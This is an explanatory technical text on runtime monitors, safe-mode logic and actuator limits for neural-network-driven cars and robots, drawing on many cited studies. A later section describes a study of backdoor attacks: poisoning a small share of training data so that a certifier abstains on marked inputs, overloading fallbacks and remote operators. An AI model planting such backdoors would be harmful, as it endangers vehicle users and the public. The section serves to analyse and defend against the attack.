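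An unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that a robot trained only with white and grey towels usually failed with a towel unlike these, but could also succeed. Conversely, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers make mistakes on their own training images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it rejects. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they recognised unusual inputs did not identify the best one for detecting errors.

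Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. They all process the same image, and the monitor raises an alarm if their steering angles differ widely. Monte Carlo dropout makes a similar comparison by running a single network several times, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off. Neither method detects the error if every run produces the same wrong angle.

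A system can also compare different sensors and models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several perception models side by side on data from cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A monitor compares the models' lists of objects, and the system ignores any model that deviates too far from the others. A second monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the system switches to a method that recognises objects in the LiDAR data by fixed geometric rules.

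Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors in vehicles. They give the example of a billboard that shows a car, which a perception model may mistake for a real one. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the system still needs some way to decide which.

Learned detectors of manipulated inputs, such as the second network in Bosch's 2020 patent, can fail against an attacker who knows them.

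### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the alarm goes off. Many recent robot studies set this threshold with conformal prediction, the kind of calibration that Park and colleagues applied to certificates. In a simple case from *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the researchers recorded 19 successful runs of a task, noted the highest score in each, and set the threshold to the largest of these 19 values.

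If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding all the others. Because the calculation uses each run's highest score, 5% is the chance of at least one false alarm during the whole run.

This bound applies only to successful runs, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limitation in their own guarantee and explain that a bound on missed failures would require examples of failures.

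The bound also assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that engineers have no data from unseen tasks when they set the threshold. If a car's threshold was set using data from summer journeys, the 5% bound no longer holds on the first snowy day. The guarantee is therefore weakest in unfamiliar conditions, which are the reason engineers add such a monitor.

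### Tests on driving systems

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) studied 265 failures in which a simulated car left the road. Some happened in rain, fog, snow or darkness, after training in sunshine. Others happened in sunshine, after the researchers had introduced faults into the networks. An autoencoder detected 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those with faulty networks, where the weather matched the training data. An ensemble of ten networks detected 100% of the first kind and 95% of the second, on average over the last three seconds before the failure, and needed less than 5 milliseconds per image.

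These figures are probably too favourable. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny drives with a sound network, so a monitor that raised the alarm in any fog would not have been penalised, even if the car could have driven through safely. The results for the faulty networks are more convincing for this reason. In milder bad weather, the ensemble's detection rate was 100% one second before the failure and 79% three seconds before.

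Unusual inputs matched failures even less closely in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026). The test used recorded drives and VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. A plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or would have hit a road user the driver avoided. Advani and colleagues measured each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

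Two monitors for unfamiliar inputs scored 0.50 and 0.53, so they were practically useless for predicting bad plans. A monitor trained on labelled failures scored 0.84 using VAD's internal features, and another scored 0.90 using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. However, no car carried out the plans, and a path 2 metres from the human driver's may be harmless. When failure meant passing within 1 metre of another road user, the monitors scored only about 0.70.

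In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), three driving models, including VAD, controlled cars in the CARLA simulator. The researchers recorded collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. They then trained a small monitor to predict from each model's internal features whether such a failure would happen within two seconds, in ordinary scenes as well as unusual ones. The monitor gave the following results on new routes, with thresholds fixed beforehand.

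| Test routes | Driving model | Failures with a warning | False alarm rate per time step | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, new set | DriveTransformer | 72.3% | 6.4% | 1.16 s |
| Bench2Drive, new set | UniAD | 71.9% | 5.5% | 1.18 s |
| Bench2Drive, new set | VAD | 69.0% | 2.7% | 1.07 s |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 68.4% | 2.9% | 1.08 s |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 50.0% | 5.6% | 0.73 s |
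| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 64.7% | 2.8% | 1.16 s |

The averages count a missed failure as zero seconds of warning. For failures that triggered an alarm, the warning came roughly 1.5 to 1.8 seconds ahead, and the test ignored alarms more than two seconds ahead. At 90 km/h, a vehicle travels 40 metres in 1.6 seconds. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes 39 metres from that speed, and moderate braking takes more than 100. In town at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 22 metres in the same time, and emergency braking takes 12.

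A car could not go into safe mode at every false alarm. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm a second on average, although they probably come in clusters.

It is also unclear whether the monitor needs access to the driving model's internals. Liang and colleagues found that it separated dangerous from harmless moments better than any of the scores they calculated from plans and predicted movements. They did not compare it with a monitor trained on the same failures using the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. That combination of inputs did best in the study by Advani and colleagues.

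Missed road users, like the pedestrian at night, are harder to detect. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored CenterPoint, a network that finds objects in LiDAR data. They counted a frame as a failure if the network missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 were failures. Their monitor summarises the network's internal activity over four successive frames to estimate whether the network has missed anything.

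To detect 95% of the failures, the monitor had to raise an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without a failure. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 15% if it raised alarms at random. At a detection rate of 50%, the false alarm rate drops to 23.9%.

The detector's own confidence predicted failures worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that frames with a missed road user tend to contain more objects, and that the network detects at least one of them with high confidence. The monitor predicted failures half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones, but this may only be because a missed object often stays missed.

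Not every miss is dangerous. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each perception error in two datasets of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. A monitor that detects every miss would therefore often restrict the car unnecessarily.

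*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proposes a more useful definition of failure, which is a perception error larger than the controller can tolerate. Engineers first specify this limit and then build a monitor to predict when the error exceeds it.

### Tests on robots

Römer and colleagues tested a failure monitor on five robot tasks. In the three simulated tasks, a robot sorted blocks, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the two real-world tasks, a robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape or pushed a chair. To provoke failures, they varied conditions such as the size of the blocks or the position of the chair.

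The monitor measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the robot's control network and how much the network's proposed movements vary when it plans several times from the same image. It raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short period, because a robot can often handle a new situation, and its proposed movements may briefly split between two good options.

The monitor detected 91% of the failed runs, on average 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. It also raised the alarm in 35% of the successful runs. When either signal alone was enough to raise the alarm, the monitor detected every failure but flagged 95% of the successful runs. An older monitor that checked only for unfamiliar images flagged 76% of the successful runs. Detection times can also mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise notes that a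 monitor that raises the alarm at the start of every run has a perfect detection time.

The version that detected 91% of the failures used a threshold without a conformal guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold, Römer and colleagues detected 72% of the failures, at a point 47% of the way through the run. False alarms occurred in 16% of the successful runs, above the guaranteed limit of 1% to 10%, depending on the setting. This was probably because the test included successful runs under altered conditions, which the calibration runs did not represent.

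## Deciding when to enter and leave safe mode

A car cannot go into safe mode at every false alarm, so its control system needs logic between the robustness check's result and the actuator to decide when to switch modes. This logic is usually a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a few modes and changes mode only under fixed conditions.

### Four modes and the conditions between them

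The lane-following car could use four modes. The numbers below are examples for a camera that delivers 20 images a second.

| Mode | What the car does | When it leaves the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Follows the network's commands | To restricted: three of the last five checks failed |
| Restricted | Slows down and limits the steering command | To normal: at least 5 seconds in this mode, and every check in the last 2 seconds passed a stricter threshold. To stopping: no recovery within 10 seconds, or third entry within 10 minutes |
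| Stopping | Brakes while a backup controller steers | To stopped: speed reaches zero |
| Stopped | Stands still with its hazard lights on | To normal: the car passes a self-test and a person agrees |

The rule about a third entry catches faults that come and go. Each episode may be short enough for the car to recover, but three in ten minutes suggest that the cause is still there. The car cannot switch from stopping back to normal driving, because a car that brakes and then speeds up after a few better images is hard for other drivers to predict.

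*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2021) describes comparable logic in a BMW system for highly automated driving. Several computers each run a small state machine that moves from an initial state to "ready" once self-diagnosis has found no fault. When the automation takes over the driving, the computers of the main channel become "active", while those of a second channel with its own sensors, brakes and steering stay "ready". A computer that fails becomes "passive". If a computer fails or stops sending signals, the others activate a fallback. A robustness check needs a similar rule that treats a missing verdict as a failed check.

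The BMW system responds to electrical and electronic failures and does not test a network's robustness. But its logic is simple enough for model checking, in which a program works through the possible sequences of states and failures up to a set depth. Schmid and colleagues used this method to find errors that they believe other analyses would have missed.

### Counting false alarms

The car runs 72,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them fail even though the network's command is acceptable, the car has 72 false alarms an hour, or more than one a minute.

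Requiring three failures in a row seems to prevent most mistaken entries into safe mode. If errors in successive images are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the car would enter safe mode by mistake about once in 14,000 hours.

In video, however, errors in successive images are rarely independent. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) therefore simulates missed road users with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object in one image depends on whether the system missed it in the previous one. Errors can also share a cause. *The missing link* (2021) describes a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position in several successive images, perhaps because of rain or snow. The car then calculates the wrong speed for that vehicle and turns left in front of it.

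Suppose 0.1% of all checks still fail by mistake, but a failed check is followed by another failure 90% of the time. The failures then come in runs that average ten images, with about seven runs an hour. Since 81% of runs last at least three images, the three-in-a-row rule removes only the shortest ones and leaves about six false alarms an hour. This is roughly 80,000 times as many as there would be if errors were independent.

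Some errors are not random. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models perception errors as random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias. If a constant bias makes a check fail, the check fails on every image, so no counting rule removes that false alarm.

A counting rule also can't make up for a check that fails too often. At the 30% failure rate that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured for smoothing on ImageNet, a new run of at least three consecutive failures would start every 2.6 seconds on average, even if the errors were independent.

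Waiting for repeated failures also delays the response to a real fault. If the fault occurs just after the camera has taken an image, the third failed image comes 0.15 seconds later. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the car travels 3 metres in that time.

The delay grows if the check misses some of the faulty images, because a single pass resets the count. Suppose the check detects a real fault in 80% of images, independently. Within five images, it produces three failures in a row in 72% of cases, but at least three failures in any order in 94%. The table therefore uses three out of five. This rule causes about six times as many false alarms as requiring three in a row, if false alarms are also independent.

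### Fitting the response into the available time

How long the system can wait before entering safe mode depends on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) describes it as the minimum time between a fault and the failure that may follow if no safety mechanism acts, so engineers have to plan for the fault that becomes dangerous fastest. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state in less than this interval. The standard calls the sum of the detection and reaction times the fault handling time interval.

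Suppose a wrong steering command accelerates the car sideways at 2 m/s², and the gap between its side and the lane line is 0.85 metres. Without a response, the car crosses the line after 0.92 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval here. A response could, for example, take the following times.

| Step | Duration | Time since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes three images that fail the check | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
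| The computer finishes the third check | 0.04 s | 0.19 s |
| The decision logic changes mode and sends a new command | 0.02 s | 0.21 s |
| The steering motor turns the wheels the other way | 0.20 s | 0.41 s |
| The car's sideways movement comes to a stop | 0.41 s | 0.82 s |

By the time the wheels point the other way, the car is moving sideways at 0.82 metres a second. Cancelling that speed with an opposite acceleration of 2 m/s² takes another 0.41 seconds, as long as all the earlier steps together. The car ends up 0.34 metres to the side of its original path, well inside its lane. If the system waited for ten failed checks instead of three, the car would drift 1.16 metres and cross the line.

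This calculation assumes that something steers the car back, which a criticality limit alone cannot do.

Schmid and colleagues allow much less time. Their decision logic has to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure. With the durations in the table, three failed images and the third check take 190 milliseconds, which leaves 10 milliseconds for everything else.

A fallback that has to start up first may come far too late. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same time intervals to attacks on a vehicle's software. Starting software containers, which is one step of the response, took up to 1.71 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 34 metres in that time. The BMW design avoids this delay by keeping the second channel in the "ready" state throughout the drive.

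The check can also run late when the computer is busy. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists six timing requirements for automated driving. One is to detect a possible missed deadline while the calculation is still running, early enough for a safe transition. Another is to express computing times as probabilities, because planning with the average is unsafe and a fixed worst case is too pessimistic. Engineers could then choose the number of noisy copies in a robustness check to keep the probability of a late result below a set value.

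### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

If the car uses the same threshold to enter and leave restricted mode, it can switch back and forth. In the earlier smoothing example, an image passed the 0.14 threshold if at least 46 of 50 noisy copies received the same label. If the network would give that label to 92% of all possible noisy copies of an image, the average count is exactly 46, and the check fails 37% of the time because of random variation in the noise. The result then changes about nine times a second, even if the scene stays the same.

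The usual remedy is hysteresis: leaving safe mode takes stronger evidence than staying out of it. The car might enter safe mode when too many counts fall below 46, but leave only after two seconds (40 counts in a row) at 48 or higher, where 48 corresponds to a radius of about 0.2. The borderline image reaches 48 only 23% of the time, so a run of 40 is practically impossible. The car therefore stays restricted until the scene becomes clearer, even if the network's output was correct.

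*Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) uses hysteresis to choose between the controllers of an unmanned boat. The system scores each controller, where lower is better, and switches only if another controller's score is better by a fixed factor.

A minimum time in each mode, known as a dwell time, also prevents rapid switching. However, *Robust output stabilization* (2009) points out that the controlled quantity can drift a long way during that time. A dwell time in normal mode would keep the car following a network after it had failed its checks. The dwell time should therefore delay only the return to normal mode, not the move to a safer one.

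### How switching can destabilise a machine

Rapid switching wears out actuators and, worse, can make the system unstable. Two controllers that each reliably steer a car back to the centre of its lane can drive it out of the lane if the system alternates between them.

In a simplified example, the car has a position error, which is its distance from the centre of the lane, and a heading error, both in suitable units. In each step, controller A replaces the position error with twice the heading error and sets the heading error to zero. Controller B replaces the heading error with twice the position error and sets the position error to zero. Either controller alone clears all errors within two steps. If the heading error is 1, for example, one step of A produces a position error of 2, and a second step of A removes it. But if the system alternates between the controllers, starting with A, the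 error grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 and keeps doubling.

Real steering controllers are less crude, but the principle is the same. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) explain in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that each switch can add energy, and that the system diverges if it switches too often to absorb that energy. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, a survey by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, reports that switching slowly enough between stable systems keeps the whole system stable. In the example, running each controller for two steps before switching is enough.

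The required time can be calculated if two quantities are known. Suppose each switch multiplies a measure of the error by at most ν, and the active controller then reduces it at a rate γ. After a time τ in the same mode, the error has changed by a factor of ν · e^(−γτ). This factor is below 1, so the error shrinks overall, if

τ > ln ν / γ.

In a simulated system in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), this limit was 1.30 seconds, or 26 checks at 20 checks a second. A car would have its own value. In the simulation, delays in the control loop also reduced the same stability margin by making errors shrink more slowly. A slow robustness check can therefore lengthen the dwell time the car needs.

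Occasional quick switches do no harm, so limiting the average switching rate is enough. Lin and Antsaklis define an average dwell time τₐ by requiring at most N₀ + t/τₐ switches in any interval of length t, where N₀ allows for a few quick switches. If the car spends at least 5 seconds in restricted mode each time it enters, it makes at most two switches (one in and one out) per 5 seconds in the long run, so its average dwell time is at least 2.5 seconds.

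These results assume that every controller is stable on its own, which nobody has proved for the neural network in the car. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, warn that a learned controller may destabilise the machine. A dwell time gives the simpler controller time to recover the car, but the network could still be unsafe when it takes over again.

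### Returning to normal operation

Automatic return to the learned controller keeps the interruption short. Jäger and colleagues designed a fallback for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. The robot switches to a simpler controller as soon as the learned controller's next command would take it outside the region from which the simpler controller can recover it. It switches back only after a minimum dwell time, and only if the learned controller's next command would keep it inside that region.

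A later version by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaces the fixed dwell time with a condition on the robot's state. The system combines the distance from the path and the heading error into a single value V, and a proof shows that the simpler controller reduces V whenever V is below a limit c. Control returns to the learned controller when V falls to αc, where α is between 0 and 1, so a robot that recovers quickly doesn't have to wait for a timer.

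Jäger and colleagues argue that dwell times are unnecessary once the robot is this close to its path, because V then guarantees stability under any switching. This seems too strong, because nothing shows that the learned controller also reduces V. Safety therefore depends on the system continuing to check each of the learned controller's commands.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a system that also returns control to a neural network automatically. When the network proposes an action from which the machine could not recover, the system stores a corrected example for retraining the network. Retraining may make the same mistake less likely, but engineers would then have to recalibrate any alarm threshold they set for the old network.

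A system should leave a robustness-triggered safe mode only when the machine is back in a safe state and the network's output passes the robustness check again. A car can be back in the centre of its lane while the low sun that caused the failed checks still shines into the camera. The network therefore has to keep processing images in safe mode, without controlling the steering, so that the system can keep checking its output.

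Before leaving safe mode, the car could test itself by running the network on stored images and comparing its outputs with the known labels. This would reveal damaged memory or a faulty processor, but not a problem caused by the low sun, because the stored images do not contain it. The test is most useful after a stop, when the car has time for it, or when the checks failed for no visible reason.

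Sometimes only a human can take the system out of safe mode. If a car stops because the scene ahead fails the check, the scene may not change, and the check can keep failing indefinitely. A person can see that the strange object on the road is a plastic bag, but that person must be available and have enough time.

### What happens when people have to respond

A driver cannot help with a response that must finish within a second. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, estimate that a person needs at least several seconds to classify an input that a network classifies in a few milliseconds. So after a failure, the BMW system prompts the driver to take over, but the fallback keeps driving until the driver does, and the car slows down by itself if the driver does not respond.

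Frequent requests can also create a backlog, even when each one is easy to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, the cars sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

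According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on during the outage, and the company halted the service until the next day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the newspaper that operators need backup remote staff for such failures. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's reporting, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Workers had to remove about 60 cars by hand.

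The blackout shows how a single event that affects many cars at once can overload a fallback that works well for single cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. However, the cars were not responding to a failed robustness check, and the remote staff did not suddenly have to steer.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions on their own. This reduces the load on staff but removes some human checks. Engineers face the same trade-off when they lower the threshold of a robustness check to avoid false alarms.

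### Triggering the fallback on purpose

An attacker can also create such an overload deliberately. Lorenz and colleagues studied networks paired with a certifier, which propagates bounds through the layers and abstains when it cannot guarantee the output. They asked whether an attacker who tampers with the network's training could later make the certifier abstain on any image that carries a certain mark.

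In the first experiments, 1% of the training images were manipulated. The share of marked images that the certifier could guarantee fell by up to 85 percentage points on handwritten digits. On German traffic signs, it fell by 16 to 46 points, depending on the training method and the size of the pixel changes that the guarantee had to cover. The paper's summary gives a drop of up to 95 points with 1% manipulated data, but in the detailed results, that figure is for an attacker who controls the entire training process, as a supplier that sells finished networks to a car manufacturer would.

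The tampering is hard to notice. On images without the mark, the certified share fell by at most about 8 points, and hardly at all in the most robustly trained networks. In the experiment with the 95-point drop, the network still labelled 98.6% of the marked images correctly, so almost every abstention on those images was a false alarm. Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences against manipulated networks. Two found nothing, and the third restored only part of the lost robustness.

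These tests used small networks and small images, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to a car's camera. In a larger traffic-sign network, the certifier could guarantee only 20% of ordinary images and 10% of marked ones, even for very small pixel changes. Lorenz and colleagues think randomized smoothing probably has the same weakness, but they did not test it.

The certifier does nothing wrong in such an attack, since it correctly refuses a guarantee that it cannot give. The damage depends on what the fallback costs. If a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains, the average cost of a decision is

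c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

The value of *a* can look small in tests on ordinary data, but an attacker can push it close to 1. For example, suppose 1,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes an employee one minute. These 100 requests an hour keep fewer than two employees busy on average. If marked signs all over a city make every car ask once every five minutes, requests rise to 12,000 an hour and occupy 200 employees.

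Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must handle the system's full load, not just occasional difficult cases. For the lane-following car, safe mode must therefore work even if the network never passes another check on that trip. The car must be able to reach a safe stopping place without using the network or waiting for a person to respond.

Many cars may also need a place to stop at the same time. During the San Francisco blackout, some robotaxis blocked others, which is difficult to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. One car stopped on a quiet street is harmless, but 50 stopped cars can block an ambulance's route.

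## Limiting the size of the control signal

A car in restricted mode still steers by the network's output, so its safety depends on how large a command the system lets through. The simplest program that enforces the criticality limit of Mummadi and colleagues is a limiter:

u_safe = max(−u_crit, min(u, u_crit)).

Here u is the network's command and u_crit is the criticality limit. The limiter passes commands between −u_crit and u_crit unchanged and replaces any command outside that range with the nearer limit. For steering, it helps to express u as the sideways acceleration the command produces. If u_crit is 1 m/s² and the network commands 2.5 m/s² to the left, the limiter sends the steering motor a command for 1 m/s² to the left.

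For a machine with several actuators, the designer must also choose whether to limit each command separately or scale them all by the same factor. Suppose a controller tells a gantry crane to move at 2 metres a second along its rails and 1 metre a second across them, and each motor is limited to 1 metre a second. Clipping each command separately gives 1 and 1, so the crane moves at 45 degrees to the rails instead of 27 and may hit something beside its intended path. Multiplying both commands by 0.5 gives 1 and 0.5, which keeps the intended direction.

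### Limiting the rate of change

A limiter on its own allows the command to jump from full left to full right between two images. Engineers therefore usually add a limit on the rate of change. If r is the highest permitted rate, T the time between two commands and u_prev the last command sent, the next command is

u_next = u_prev + max(−rT, min(u_safe − u_prev, rT)).

At 20 commands a second and r = 2 m/s³, each command differs from the last by at most 0.1 m/s². A single mislabelled image then has almost no effect, because the command for the next image reverses the small change.

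For steering, r is a limit on sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes. *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of measures of driving risk, lists target values of 0.1 g/s (about 1 m/s³) for safety in bends and 0.5 g/s (about 4.9 m/s³) from UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment.

A rate limit slows down corrections as well as errors. With a limit of 2 m/s³, changing the car's lateral acceleration from 1 m/s² left to 1 m/s² right takes one second, and the car still accelerates to the left for the first half of that second.

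The order in which the two limits are applied matters when the car enters safe mode. Suppose the car is in a bend that requires 1.6 m/s² when safe mode reduces the criticality limit to 1 m/s². If the rate limit is applied last, as in the formula, the command takes 0.3 seconds to fall to the criticality limit and exceeds it until then. If the rate limit is applied first, the command drops at once and the passengers feel a jolt.

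Leaving safe mode can also cause a jump in steering. Steering software often adds up the car's distance from the lane centre over time and steers harder the longer the error lasts. If the car spends 5 seconds half a metre off centre, this sum keeps growing even though the limiter removes the extra steering. When the limit rises again, the accumulated correction reaches the motor and the car overshoots the centre. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by pausing the sum while the limiter is cutting the command. A network that uses its own past commands as an input has a similar problem, so its input should be the commands the motor actually received.

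### Deriving the limit from a tolerable effect

To choose u_crit, engineers can work backwards from a physical effect that they are willing to accept. For a robot arm, this might be a contact force. For a car, the sideways acceleration a in a bend of radius R at speed v is

a = v²/R,

or v² times the curvature of the path, since curvature is 1/R. A limit of 1 m/s² allows a radius of 900 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 100 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

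The steering motor turns the wheels to an angle, so the limiter has to convert the acceleration limit into an angle. For small angles and a car that doesn't slide, the front-wheel angle in radians is roughly L/R, where L is the distance between the axles and R is the radius of the turn. The table uses L = 2.8 metres and a limit of 1 m/s².

| Speed | Tightest possible bend | Front-wheel angle |
|---|---|---|
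| 10 m/s | 100 m | 1.6° |
| 20 m/s | 400 m | 0.40° |
| 30 m/s | 900 m | 0.18° |

No single fixed angle suits all three speeds. A limit of 1.6 degrees would allow a sideways acceleration of 9 m/s² at 30 m/s, about the most that ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. Lowering the limit to 0.18 degrees would prevent the car from following any bend with a radius under 900 metres, even in town. The criticality limit of 3 degrees in the earlier steering example corresponds to a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² only at about 7 m/s (26 km/h).

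The limiter must therefore calculate the permitted angle in every control cycle, as L · a_max/v², where a_max is the highest acceptable sideways acceleration. This makes the limit only as reliable as the speed measurement. If the sensor reports 10 m/s when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the limiter permits nine times the intended angle. Using the highest reading from several wheel sensors is safer, because most errors then make the limit too strict rather than too loose.

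The value of a_max depends on how far the car may drift before something else corrects it. Suppose a wrong command accelerates the car sideways at a for a time T on a straight road, and a driver or backup controller then steers back equally hard. The car drifts ½aT² before the correction starts and another ½aT² while it loses its sideways speed. The total is aT², so a tolerable drift d gives

a_max = d/T².

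With 0.85 metres between the car's side and the lane line, the lateral acceleration limit is 5 m/s² if the response comes after 0.41 seconds, as in the earlier timing example. The limit falls to about 1 m/s² for a response after 0.9 seconds and 0.2 m/s² for one after 2 seconds.

The limit on lateral acceleration must be high enough for the car to follow the road. The earlier bend, with a radius of 400 metres, requires 1.6 m/s² at 25 m/s. If the limiter allows that much, a wrong command on a straight road must be corrected within 0.73 seconds to keep the car in its lane. If the correction takes longer, no single limit lets the car follow the bend and also keeps it in its lane after an error.

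If nothing corrects the car, the limit u_crit has to be impractically small. The restricted mode described earlier can last 10 seconds. To keep a constant wrong command from moving the car more than 0.85 metres in that time, u_crit would have to be 0.017 m/s². The tightest bend the car could follow at 25 m/s would then have a radius of 37 kilometres.

One way to ease this conflict is to limit how far the command may differ from what the road requires, rather than from zero. If a stored map shows a left-hand bend that needs 1.6 m/s², the limiter could allow 1.3 to 1.9 m/s² to the left. The vehicle can then take the bend, and the range of possible errors is much narrower, but the limiter needs a correct map and a position estimate that does not come from the network.

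### Limits on engines, assisted cars and industrial motors

Machines in everyday use already contain limits of this kind, though none of the examples here uses a robustness check to trigger the limit. Engine control is an older example. In a car with an electronic throttle, the accelerator pedal has no mechanical connection to the engine, so a software error could make the car accelerate by itself. A Porsche patent, *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011), describes a method for monitoring the computer that controls the engine's torque. The method derives a maximum acceptable torque from the driver's request and calculates the actual torque from the engine's operating variables. Related designs estimate the actual torque from the amount of injected fuel and trigger a fault response if the estimate exceeds the maximum.

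Unlike the limiter, the monitor uses a maximum that changes with the pedal, so 100 newton metres of torque may be normal when the driver is pressing the pedal and a serious fault when the driver is not. The monitor also checks what the engine is doing rather than the command the engine received, so it can detect some faults that arise after the command.

An automated car has no pedal input to compare with the network's command. Only the network, or other software that uses the same sensors, specifies what the car should do. The command can therefore be checked only against fixed physical limits or an independent estimate of what the road requires.

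*Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* describes torque monitoring as a well-established function in conventional engines and presents a version for an electric vehicle. An electric motor can brake the car as well as drive it, so the monitor has to account for unwanted torque in both directions.

openpilot, driver-assistance software from the US company comma.ai, is closer to the lane-following car because a neural network determines the path. comma.ai's models since 2021 no longer refer to lane lines or other features that programmers chose by hand. The company describes the model in *openpilot 0.11* as the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation, where neural networks also generate the driving videos. The limits do not depend on how that network reaches its output.

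The *Safety* page of openpilot's documentation lists two main requirements for the design. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. comma.ai bases the actuator limits on ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the standards for lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control. Under these limits, maximum steering actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways.

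If the acceleration is constant, that corresponds to about 2.5 m/s². The car drifts further than the metre, because by then it is moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. A driver who steers back equally hard needs another metre to stop this movement, and one who steers back at 5 m/s² needs about half a metre. The lane line is 0.85 metres away, so the car crosses it in either case. The limit therefore gives an attentive driver a chance to recover but does not keep the car in its lane.

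In *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), comma.ai changed how it expresses these limits for some Tesla models. The new angle limits keep the maximum sideways acceleration and jerk the same at all speeds. comma.ai planned to extend this scheme to other cars that it steers by angle, including some from Toyota, Ford and Nissan. The scheme uses the same speed-dependent conversion as the table above.

The release also added software that estimates how long each car takes to reach the sideways acceleration that openpilot commands. This delay comes from processing, the steering actuator and the response of the steering, and it varies even between cars of the same model. The first version only collected estimates for validation. For a criticality limit, engineers have to include the delay in T, because the car keeps following the old command for a short time after the limiter reduces it.

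In 2018, comma.ai limited acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². Different limits make sense because unwanted acceleration and unwanted braking create different dangers. But a car braking at 3.5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 57 metres to stop.

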